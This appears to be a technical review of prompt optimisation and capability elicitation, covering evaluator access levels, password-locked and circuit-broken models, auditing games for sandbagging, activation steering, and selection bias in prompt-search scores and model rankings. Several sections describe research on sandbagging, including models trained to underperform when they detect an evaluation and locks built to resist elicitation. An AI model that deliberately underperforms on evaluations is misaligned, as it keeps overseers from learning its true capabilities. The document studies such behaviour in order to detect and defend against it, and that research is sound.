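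However, even unreadable prompts can transfer to other models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) used Vicuna to find 100 mostly unintelligible prompts that had the same effect as ordinary ones. GPT-4 gave more than half of them the top rating on every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku. The searches started from text written by GPT-4, so some meaningful words may have survived.

Soft prompts are harder to move between models. *Don't Start Over*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, proposes an adapter that avoids retraining them from scratch after a model upgrade.

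### Levels of access for outside evaluators

A provider can give selected evaluators more access than its customers have. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which would help a prompt search in a different way:

| Level | Access to the model | What it adds to a prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release, which can include full reasoning, a version without refusal training, and safety filters turned off | Complete transcripts, and fewer refusals that look like inability |
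| AL2, grey-box | Also log-probabilities, control over sampling, a view of internal activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Finer scores from fewer rollouts |
| AL3, white-box | Also gradients and the ability to change internal states | Prompt tuning and gradient-guided searches over words |

The list for AL2 includes observing how the model encodes its input, but black-box tuning also requires the evaluator to supply embeddings. An evaluator who wanted to use it would need to negotiate for that access specifically. Even AL3 doesn't require the company to hand over the weights, because evaluators can work through a special interface while the model stays on the company's servers.

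The levels also cover information about the model. At AL1, the company might disclose only the model's system prompt and available tools. AL2 could add the sampling settings used in the released product, and AL3 the design of the scaffold around the model. These details let an evaluator run the search under the conditions that users will face.

A search also needs enough time, because each round depends on the results of the previous one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer period has a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model until release, and the prompt may end up optimised for a version that nobody uses.

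## Prompts compared with training as a way to find hidden abilities

Evaluators can look for an ability that ordinary prompts miss by searching for a better prompt or, if they can train the model, by training it. A prompt can only elicit what the model's existing weights already do with text. Training changes the weights, so it can elicit abilities that prompts can't, but it may also teach the model an ability it didn't have before.

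### What a prompt can't change inside the model

Language models combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, an attention layer gives earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that a prefix can't change the relative sizes of these weights within the layer where it acts.

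Suppose a token divides its attention among three words of a question as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. With a prefix of one vector, the layer's output changes from t to

(1 − a)t + ab,

where a is the share of attention the prefix takes and b is a vector that doesn't depend on the question. Fine-tuning can change how the layer assigns attention, so it could make the third word count most.

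The proof assumes that the layer's other inputs stay the same. This is true in the first layer for any prompt placed before the text, but the prefix alters the inputs to later layers, so their attention can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. This is compatible with the theorem, because a prefix takes attention away from the text and also affects later layers. A prompt can also get around the limit by making the model reason in writing, which gives the model new text to attend to.

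Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning scored 0%. Another had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2) with nothing in the input to show which one applied, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector raised accuracy on any chosen task to at least 90%.

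Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model reached 93% accuracy at sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, a combination it had never done in training. But it reached only 1% at replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. LoRA taught a four-layer model this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%, so having too few trainable values can't be the only reason the prefix failed.

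*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a related proof for single-layer transformers, using a small dataset that fine-tuning can fit but prompt tuning can't. Neither result sets a definite limit for large models, a question Petrov and colleagues leave open. They later showed that a prefix could produce almost any behaviour in a model with certain specially chosen weights, so what a prompt can elicit depends on the weights that training has produced.

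### A mixture of tasks that no prompt can select

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a predictor that works out from its context which task it faces. Their example is a model trained on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for another head is

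(h + 1)/(n + 2).

A prompt is a series of extra flips placed before the real ones. To prepare the model for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a tester could use 100 flips with 20 heads, after which the model's predicted probability of heads is 21/102, or 20.6%. More generally, if the model is an ideal predictor and its training covered the target task, a long enough prompt can make it nearly optimal for that task.

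Now suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen at random, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. The table gives the probability of another head after a run of heads:

| Heads in a row | Ideal for the two coins | No prompt | Prompt of 3 heads, 3 tails | Prompt of 8 heads, 2 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 68% | 67% | 56% | 77% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% | 60% | 79% |
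| 10 | 80% | 92% | 78% | 86% |

No prompt can make the model match the ideal prediction, which levels off at 80% because neither coin lands heads more often than that. With any prompt, the model's prediction keeps rising towards 100% as more heads appear. A balanced prompt slows the rise, but it also makes the model learn too little from the first few flips.

Genewein and colleagues confirmed this with a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network. They tried all 64 prompts of six flips and trained soft prompts. For a single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors was optimal and beat the best sequence of six flips. For the two coins, no prompt was optimal, even when they lengthened the soft prompt to 25 vectors. Fine-tuning all the weights gave optimal performance on both networks.

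The limit is less clear for a large language model. Its training data probably includes text about bags containing two coins, so the mixture may itself be a task it has learned, and a sentence in the prompt could select it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new to a model whose training data covers so much. Evaluators are also usually looking for a single ability, which is the case more favourable to prompting. But the positive result shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a search would find it.

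### Measuring recovery with a password-locked model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models for which such a prompt certainly exists. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tester tries to recover the strong performance without the password, and the score with the password shows how much there was to find:

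recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password).

If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a method that raises its score to 60% without the password has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, the 70% would be unknown.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with 7 billion weights on writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution.

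Training a model on demonstrations from one area often unlocked others. For example, training on one type of mathematics problem unlocked the other types, and this usually worked even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from an area that the researchers had never locked were no more effective.

Fine-tuning was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, often left accuracy far below the ceiling, however many answers the researchers used. On the bug-explaining task, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

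Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on code and bug explanations, but only when the locked model sometimes gave a good answer that training could reinforce. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject. The need for occasional good answers is a serious weakness for evaluators looking for abilities beyond those of human experts, because such answers may be rare and nobody can write demonstrations to train on instead.

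The experiments provide little evidence about prompting. The MMLU prompts always included one correctly answered question, but the researchers had trained the model to answer badly after such an example, so the example didn't open the lock. They consider their models poorly suited to judging prompting methods because they made no special effort to make the locks resist prompts.

### Fixed prompts against fine-tuning

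*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and the steering of internal activations. It tested them on ordinary password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which were trained further so that their activations differ when the password is absent. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could elicit hidden abilities in that study and steering failed, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

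*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the two kinds of Mistral model from that study. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Instruct" models have had general training in following instructions, unlike "base" models.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
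|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Five examples, with selected attention heads switched off | 58.4 | 52.7 | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Training only the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

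Attention heads are the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. Niyigaba and colleagues selected heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed. Switching them off added at most 1.4 points to the result with five examples. The paper doesn't report these models' accuracy with the password, so recovery can't be calculated from its figures.

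On the ordinary locked models, five examples in the prompt beat full fine-tuning by about 30 points on the base model and 34 on the instruct model. The amount of training may explain why this seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments, and if they used as few here, fine-tuning had far less data than the few hundred answers needed on MMLU. The comparison therefore shows that a prompt can make better use of a few examples than training does, but it doesn't show that prompts are generally stronger. On the circuit-broken instruct model, accuracy with both prompts was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

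Prompts were much less dependable on models that the researchers had simply instructed to give wrong answers. These are MMLU accuracies, again in per cent:

| Model | Instruction alone | With five examples | With the first words supplied | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 42.3 | 60.1 |
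| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 74.5 |

A prompt with five examples raised Qwen's accuracy by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by 9. A tester who used only that prompt would have badly underestimated three of the four models. The effect of fine-tuning was more consistent across models but varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points for Qwen and Llama.

### Looking for sandbagging without knowing the answer

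In these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld this from the testers. A "red team" fine-tuned five models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two were password-locked to simulate sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and three were benign. The red team had to show that each sandbagging model scored at least 10 points higher on some evaluation with its password than without it. It could also give models odd habits, such as switching languages, that might make a benign model look suspicious.

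A "blue team" then had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1. It classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

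Training on a single correct demonstration from the evaluation in question nevertheless restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, whereas prompting was unreliable. Demonstrations from evaluations on which the model wasn't sandbagging did not work. The blue team still did badly at telling sandbagging models from benign ones, because the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

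This ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on examples from the evaluation itself as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. Their study had only one blue team and ten models, counting those from a practice game, and the evaluations all had clear right answers. So we can't estimate from this study how often the method would work elsewhere.

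### Setting an activation directly

In August 2026, Le and colleagues showed that steering could match fine-tuning on many locked models. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v of length 1. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces an activation h with

h − (h · v)v + t*v,

where h · v is the position of the activation along v and t* is its average position in honest answers. The edit changes that position to t* and leaves everything else in the activation alone. On one small model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 60% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. This may explain why earlier steering failed, since a push that stops short of the threshold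 has little effect.

Le and colleagues tested the method on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions and editing five layers in each:

| Method | Share of hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94–101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0–3% |
| The same edit along a random direction | 0–1% |

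Grafting doesn't change the weights, and two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers were enough to find the direction. But the honest answers came from running the model with its password, which a real tester wouldn't have. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password on one small model, recovery fell to about 28%. Fine-tuning used demonstrations instead of the password, so the comparison between the two methods is biased in grafting's favour.

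A tester does not need honest answers on the dangerous task itself. A direction found with school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge. But the direction had to come from the same kind of underperformance, because directions taken from models instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to do so.

Grafting failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models, fine-tuning seemed to recover 89% when answers were scored only by the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when only coherent text counted. The multiple-choice scores for circuit-broken models, including the 60.8% in Niyigaba and colleagues' experiment,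 may therefore overstate how much usable ability was recovered.

### Few of these tests involved an optimised prompt

These studies mostly compare training with prompts that nobody had optimised:

| Study | Prompts tested on models with a known hidden ability | Automatic search for a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | One solved example, on MMLU only | No |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Five solved examples; a fixed start to the answer | No |
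| Taylor and colleagues | The blue team's own prompting | None listed among the team's methods |
| Le and colleagues | A trained soft prompt, on a circuit-broken model | Yes |

The soft prompt recovered at most 2%. This is weak evidence against prompt optimisation, because fine-tuning also did badly on that model, and Le and colleagues report no soft-prompt result on an ordinary lock. The poor results for prompting in the auditing game are also weak evidence of what GEPA or ProTeGi would have found with the same models and many rollouts.

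Running such an optimiser on a locked model is the kind of check that METR suggested. The optimiser would be unlikely to find the password, because the model's errors contain no clue to it. It would have to unlock the model another way, as the five solved examples did with the Mistral models. Like reinforcement learning, it might get stuck if every attempt scores zero, although written feedback on the answers could still help.

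A search may do better than a single prompt, since the best fixed prompt differed from model to model in Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments. Even a simple search that tried both prompts and kept the better one would have avoided the 9-point drop on Mistral-24B, though it would still have left that model 34 points behind fine-tuning.

### Whether locked models resemble real ones

A method that recovers hidden abilities from a password-locked model might fail on a model that underperforms for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locks may rely on a simple rule, while a real model's behaviour could depend on its context in more complicated ways. They had also trained the models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. The weak answers were imitations of strong ones, so reinforcement learning may have had more partial successes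 to build on than it would with a real model.

They tested part of this objection with small models that learned the lock from the start of training instead of having it added afterwards. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same recovery, but the number was still small. This suggests that adding the lock late makes elicitation easier but doesn't fully explain why elicitation succeeds. The task was a toy one, applying simple functions to four digits.

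Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another kind of model, which had no password and answered wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95–101% of the hidden ability in three model families. But in a version where the model wrote its answers freely, three of four repeated training runs produced a model whose ability no edit could recover while keeping the writing fluent. Success with one kind of locked model is therefore a poor guide to success with another.

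The test models could also be harder to catch than real ones in some respects. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that did reason about sandbagging might reveal it in its transcript.

### Telling a revealed ability from a taught one

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability. The transformer that learned to sort digits in descending order had no such ability before training, but a tester who saw only its final score of 85% might have thought the ability had been hidden in the model all along. Prompts can also supply an ability that the model lacked. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but they exclude prompts that effectively provide the ability. By this standard, a prompt may tell a model to act as a professional translator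 but may not give it a French–English dictionary.

Soft prompts can supply abilities too. Genewein and colleagues trained them for a transformer with random weights, which then came close to ideal predictions for flips of coins with random bias. Its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. A tester who gets a high score with a soft prompt can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model to see how much of the score the soft prompt can produce by itself.

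One control for fine-tuning is to limit what the demonstrations can teach. A single solved programming problem can't contain the knowledge needed to solve hundreds of others, so a large gain from one demonstration points to an existing ability. Testing on a different subject gives stronger evidence. If demonstrations in one subject improve performance in another, the model probably already had the second ability, although the training might also have taught it something general, such as the required answer format.

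As another control, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's bad answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers contained little that the model wasn't already showing, so some of the hidden ability seems to have returned because training disturbed the lock. The effect was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, but it means that a rise in accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't have to come from the content of the examples.

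The auditing game shows why a tester also needs a comparison model. Suppose a suspect model's score rises from 20% to 65% after training on a few demonstrations, while the score of a model known to be benign rises from 20% to 30% after the same training. About 10 of the suspect model's 45 points could then come from the training teaching the task or improving the answer format. The other 35 would suggest a hidden ability but wouldn't prove one, because a more capable model may learn faster from the same examples.

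Grafting comes closest to ruling out the possibility that the method taught the model the ability. It sets the same position for every question, so it can't supply the answers, and the random-direction control shows that disturbing the model isn't enough to bring out the ability. But the tester needs access to the activations and some honest answers to start from.

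## How prompt optimisation changes measured scores and rankings

Selection bias makes the winning score in a prompt search too high on average. The size of the bias depends mainly on the number of validation items and the number of candidate prompts.

### How much of the best score is luck

A candidate prompt's score on n validation items is the average of n right-or-wrong results. If its true accuracy is a, the standard error of that score is √(a(1 − a)/n). With a = 0.7 and n = 50, this is √(0.21/50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

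Now suppose the search tests 32 candidates that all have this accuracy and make independent errors. Their scores are 32 draws from roughly the same normal distribution, and the highest of 32 such draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. In general,

selection bias ≈ κ × √(a(1 − a)/n),

where κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. Here the bias is 2.07 × 6.5, or about 13 points. The search would report about 83% for a prompt that is right 70% of the time and is no better than the other 31.

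The table shows the bias in points for other searches, again with a true accuracy of 70%:

| Candidates | κ | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 100 raises the bias by only a fifth, while using four times as many items halves it. Researchers sometimes replace κ with √(2 ln k), where k is the number of candidates. Hu and Tang note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) that this approximation is accurate only when k is large. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

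The independent errors in this example make the bias larger than it would usually be. Candidates in a real search answer the same items, and rewrites of one prompt often get the same ones right. If the validation set happens to be easy, all 32 scores rise together and no candidate gains an advantage. Only the items on which candidates disagree can decide the winner. If two typical candidates differ in correctness on a share q of the items, the bias becomes

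κ × √(q/(2n)).

Independent candidates with 70% accuracy differ on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of items, which gives the same 13-point bias as before. If rewrites differ on only 10% of items, the bias is about 6.5 points.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. In the statistical model that Hu and Tang use, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

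s²/(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the noise that they don't share. If s is 3 points and e is 4, measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 32 candidates then leads the average one by about 10.4 points, of which 36%, or 3.7 points, is real. When Hu and Tang selected prompts on 16 items, the real share was between 1% and 51%, depending on the model and task.

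A fresh test set removes the bias because luck on the validation items doesn't carry over to new ones. The test score can still be too high or too low by chance, but its average over many such test sets would equal the prompt's true accuracy. The bias returns if researchers use test scores to choose a prompt, as Pryzant and colleagues partly did with ProTeGi.

Separate test data is necessary even when the model's weights never change and it therefore can't memorise the items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the problem comes from using the same data to choose an option and to report its score, whatever is being compared. A researcher who tries ten prompts by hand, or ten versions of a questionnaire, faces the same problem.

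### Reported gains against real ones

Hu and Tang measured this bias in GEPA's own validation scores. The target model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B was the optimiser model. These are the average gains, in points, from five searches of 1,000 rollouts each:

| Task | Gain on 16 validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
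| Identifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Reported gains were most misleading when the starting prompt was already good. When GEPA started from the best prompt it had found earlier and used 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The published GEPA results don't have this problem, because Agrawal and colleagues reported scores on separate test sets.

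A larger validation set made GEPA's reports more accurate but did not lead to better prompts. With 2,250 rollouts, searches that used 16 validation items collected 91 candidates and those that used 256 collected 9, yet their real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. Small validation sets leave more of the budget for trying new prompts, which seems to make up for the poorer choice among them. MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set. Its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points, perhaps because Hu and Tang gave it nearly the same pool of instructions with both set sizes.

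A tester can therefore search with a small validation set and still report an unbiased result by scoring on fresh items at the end. In a separate experiment, Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, then scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still typically off by about 6 points.

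When fresh items aren't available, comparing a gain with what luck would produce helps identify gains that may not be real. Giummarra and colleagues did this for their GEPA searches on DeepSeek V4 Flash, using a score that combined accuracy with format and completed calls. On HotpotQA, the best of nine candidates gained 1.3 points on 100 validation items. In simulations where no candidate was truly better, the best of nine typically gained 2.6 points. On the test set, the selected prompt scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt. On mathematics, the validation gain was 6.0 points, larger than the gain in 95% of the simulated searches, and the test gain was 4.4 points.

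Some gains disappear for reasons other than selection bias. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice added to the prompt. On HotpotQA, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0.62 to 0.78 on the 100 items used for selection but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.79 on the 500 test items. The starting scores differ by 20 points, which is too much for chance with samples of this size, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way, such as how the program presented the questions.

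The scoring rule can also introduce selection. Some evaluations report accuracy on the group of items where a model does worst, such as its weakest language, so they select the lowest group score as well as the highest prompt score. On the three benchmarks in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the gain expected from luck was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test.

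The worst-group score can also understate how much the weakest group improved. One GEPA prompt raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy at detecting toxic comments in Amharic, its worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. The worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points because accuracy in German fell slightly, making German the new lowest.

### When a score rises and an instruction is broken

A scoring rule often checks only part of what a prompt tells the model to do. Han and Kim ran experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 to test what happens to the instructions that the rule does not check.

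On HotpotQA, the starting prompt told Haiku to output only a JSON object, cite paragraphs from the context, keep the answer to 20 words and reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the context didn't contain enough information. The optimisers used only exact match as their objective. The researchers made 150 of the 450 test questions unanswerable by removing the relevant paragraphs.

Exact match more than doubled even with outputs limited to 200 tokens, but the optimised prompts seemed to make Haiku much worse at meeting the other requirements. The table gives the net increase in violations (new violations minus repaired ones) as a percentage of all 450 items.

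| | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with no readable JSON object, 200 tokens | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Citations, 200 tokens | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| Citations, 1,024 tokens | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Length of answer, 200 tokens | +26.6 | +46.1 | +13.6 |
| Length of answer, 1,024 tokens | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Admitting a question is unanswerable, 200 tokens | +18.9 | +22.4 | +10.4 |
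| Admitting a question is unanswerable, 1,024 tokens | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Nearly all the new violations at 200 tokens came from outputs that the limit cut off during the reasoning, before the JSON object appeared. Under the rules Han and Kim had fixed in advance, these outputs counted as breaking every content requirement. They accounted for 98% of the new citation violations. With the 1,024-token limit, every output contained a readable object and the extra violations disappeared.

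Under the starting prompt, Haiku correctly declined to answer 89% of the unanswerable questions. With the optimised prompts, this fell to between 22% and 58% at the short limit, which a tester could easily misread as Haiku having started to guess. At the longer limit, it was between 88% and 90%.

At both limits, outputs still broke the instruction to return only JSON. This did not lower the score, because the scoring program takes the first JSON object it finds and ignores any text before it. Reasoning can improve the answer, so a prompt that produces it scores higher as long as the object still fits within the limit. Optimising for the score therefore did not discourage breaking the instruction, even though the prompt kept the key phrases of the original requirements in 61 of the 63 cases that Han and Kim checked.

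Whether the added text matters depends on the software that receives the output. A program that extracts the JSON object would work better with the optimised prompts, while one that accepts only JSON would fail whenever Haiku wrote its reasoning first. More than 90% of the starting prompt's outputs also failed a strict check, but most of those failures came from formatting marks around the object, which are easy to strip.

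Han and Kim also tried scoring any output that broke a requirement as zero. At the short limit, this raised the share of GEPA's outputs that passed the strict JSON check from 19% to 74%, but exact match fell from 0.54 to 0.47. TextGrad's exact match fell by 14 points. Under this rule, MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its question-answering searches, and Han and Kim did not establish why.

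These side effects may be less common elsewhere. On SQuAD 2.0, every output contained a readable object even at 200 tokens, and the optimised prompts made Haiku better at recognising unanswerable questions. The study used a single target model and allowed each search at most 500 calls to it.

### When the leading model changes

Prompt optimisation can change how models rank, because it can help some models more than others. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used HELM, a public framework for comparing language models, to test six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks. They compared HELM's standard prompts with four alternatives. Using the best alternative for each model raised average accuracy by about 6 points and changed the order of the models on five of the seven benchmarks.

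Most of the gain came from making the models reason step by step:

| Prompting method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in a different template | 61.4% |
| That template with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Reasoning with optimised examples, or with optimised instructions and examples | 66.3% |

The last row shows the average result for two optimisers, one of them MIPROv2. They added almost nothing on average but helped in some cases. On IFEval, for example, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's score from 65.4% to 75.3%, and MIPROv2 raised it to 78.8%.

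Aali and colleagues chose each model's best method by test score, which introduces selection bias. The effect on the average must be small, because step-by-step reasoning alone gives a gain of 5.7 points without any selection among methods.

The changes in ranking make sense given which models were already reasoning. o3 Mini, the only one of the six that reasoned by default, gained 2.3 points on average, while Qwen3 4B gained 12.6. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% with the best prompts. With the standard prompt, o3 Mini worked through each calculation while Claude mostly answered directly, so those scores are weak evidence of which model was better at medical arithmetic.

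That example also shows why a count of changed rankings can mislead. A 13-point gap disappeared, which is far too large a change to be noise. But Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each score, so the two models are best described as tied.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, reported even larger changes. They compared five leading models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public datasets and five from industry. They measured agreement between the default and optimised rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

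τ = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings and D is the number in the opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no overall agreement.

The average Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimisation was 0.23 when TextGrad optimised the instructions for all eight datasets, and 0.36 when MIPRO optimised both instructions and examples for the three public datasets. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.23 means that about 62% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

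Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the default rankings. On 300 GSM8K questions, the five default scores ranged from 80.7% to 85.0%. Five equally good models with independent errors would typically spread over about 5 points, so the default ranking contained hardly any information about which model was better. On OpenbookQA, a set of simple science questions, four of the five models scored between 95.0% and 97.4%. Three of the industry test sets had fewer than 75 items, and one of those, on converting requests into database queries, had no separate test data. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the searches, so we can't tell how much a second run would have reordered the models.

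Optimisation did reveal a clearer difference between models on GSM8K, where scores then ranged from 82.0% to 93.0%. An open-weight model with 8 billion weights came first, rising from 81.3% to 93.0%. At least part of its gain came from putting its answers last, because the scoring program took the last number in each output as the answer. In one problem, the model correctly found that 91 trees were left but ended its answer with "after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. The optimised prompt told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end.

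Several losses had equally superficial causes. One model's accuracy on OpenbookQA fell from 97.4% to 85.4% after MIPRO rewrote the prompt, which Sadjoli and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format. On a general knowledge test, another model answered all the worked examples in its optimised prompt before the real question, and the scoring program read only the first answer.

Embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for searching and sorting, have the same problem. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts per task. One model rose from fifth to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could rank first if someone chose the best prompts for it and the worst for its rivals.

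### One shared prompt or one for each model

Using the same prompt for every model keeps the conditions equal and makes the comparison easy to repeat. It also rewards models that work well without special wording. Aali and colleagues note that HELM's designers chose simple prompts partly because they wanted models that don't need "model-specific incantations".

But the same wording may not suit all the models equally. HELM's standard prompts put the five models that didn't reason by default at a disadvantage. In one of the industry tasks, extracting data from delivery notes, the default prompt led one of the models Sadjoli and colleagues tested to return empty values. That model scored 24.6% with the default prompt and 73.1% with a prompt optimised for it.

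A shared prompt is especially unfair if someone has optimised it on one of the models being compared. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, four prompts tuned on Gemma 3 12B significantly improved its accuracy on the group where it had done worst. None of these gains carried over to GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, even though both were about as accurate as Gemma with the starting prompt. Two of the prompts made GPT-4o mini significantly worse, and one of those also made Qwen worse. A leaderboard that used these prompts for all three models would favour Gemma.

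Tuning a prompt for each model avoids this and comes closer to measuring the best that each can do. However, the result then also depends on the search. A larger budget, a better optimiser or a lucky run could put a weaker model ahead. The result can also depend on which model writes the prompts. In Sadjoli and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote them for all five models. One model answered every example in its prompt, and they suspect that GPT-4o had written the prompt as if that model would recognise the examples without being told.

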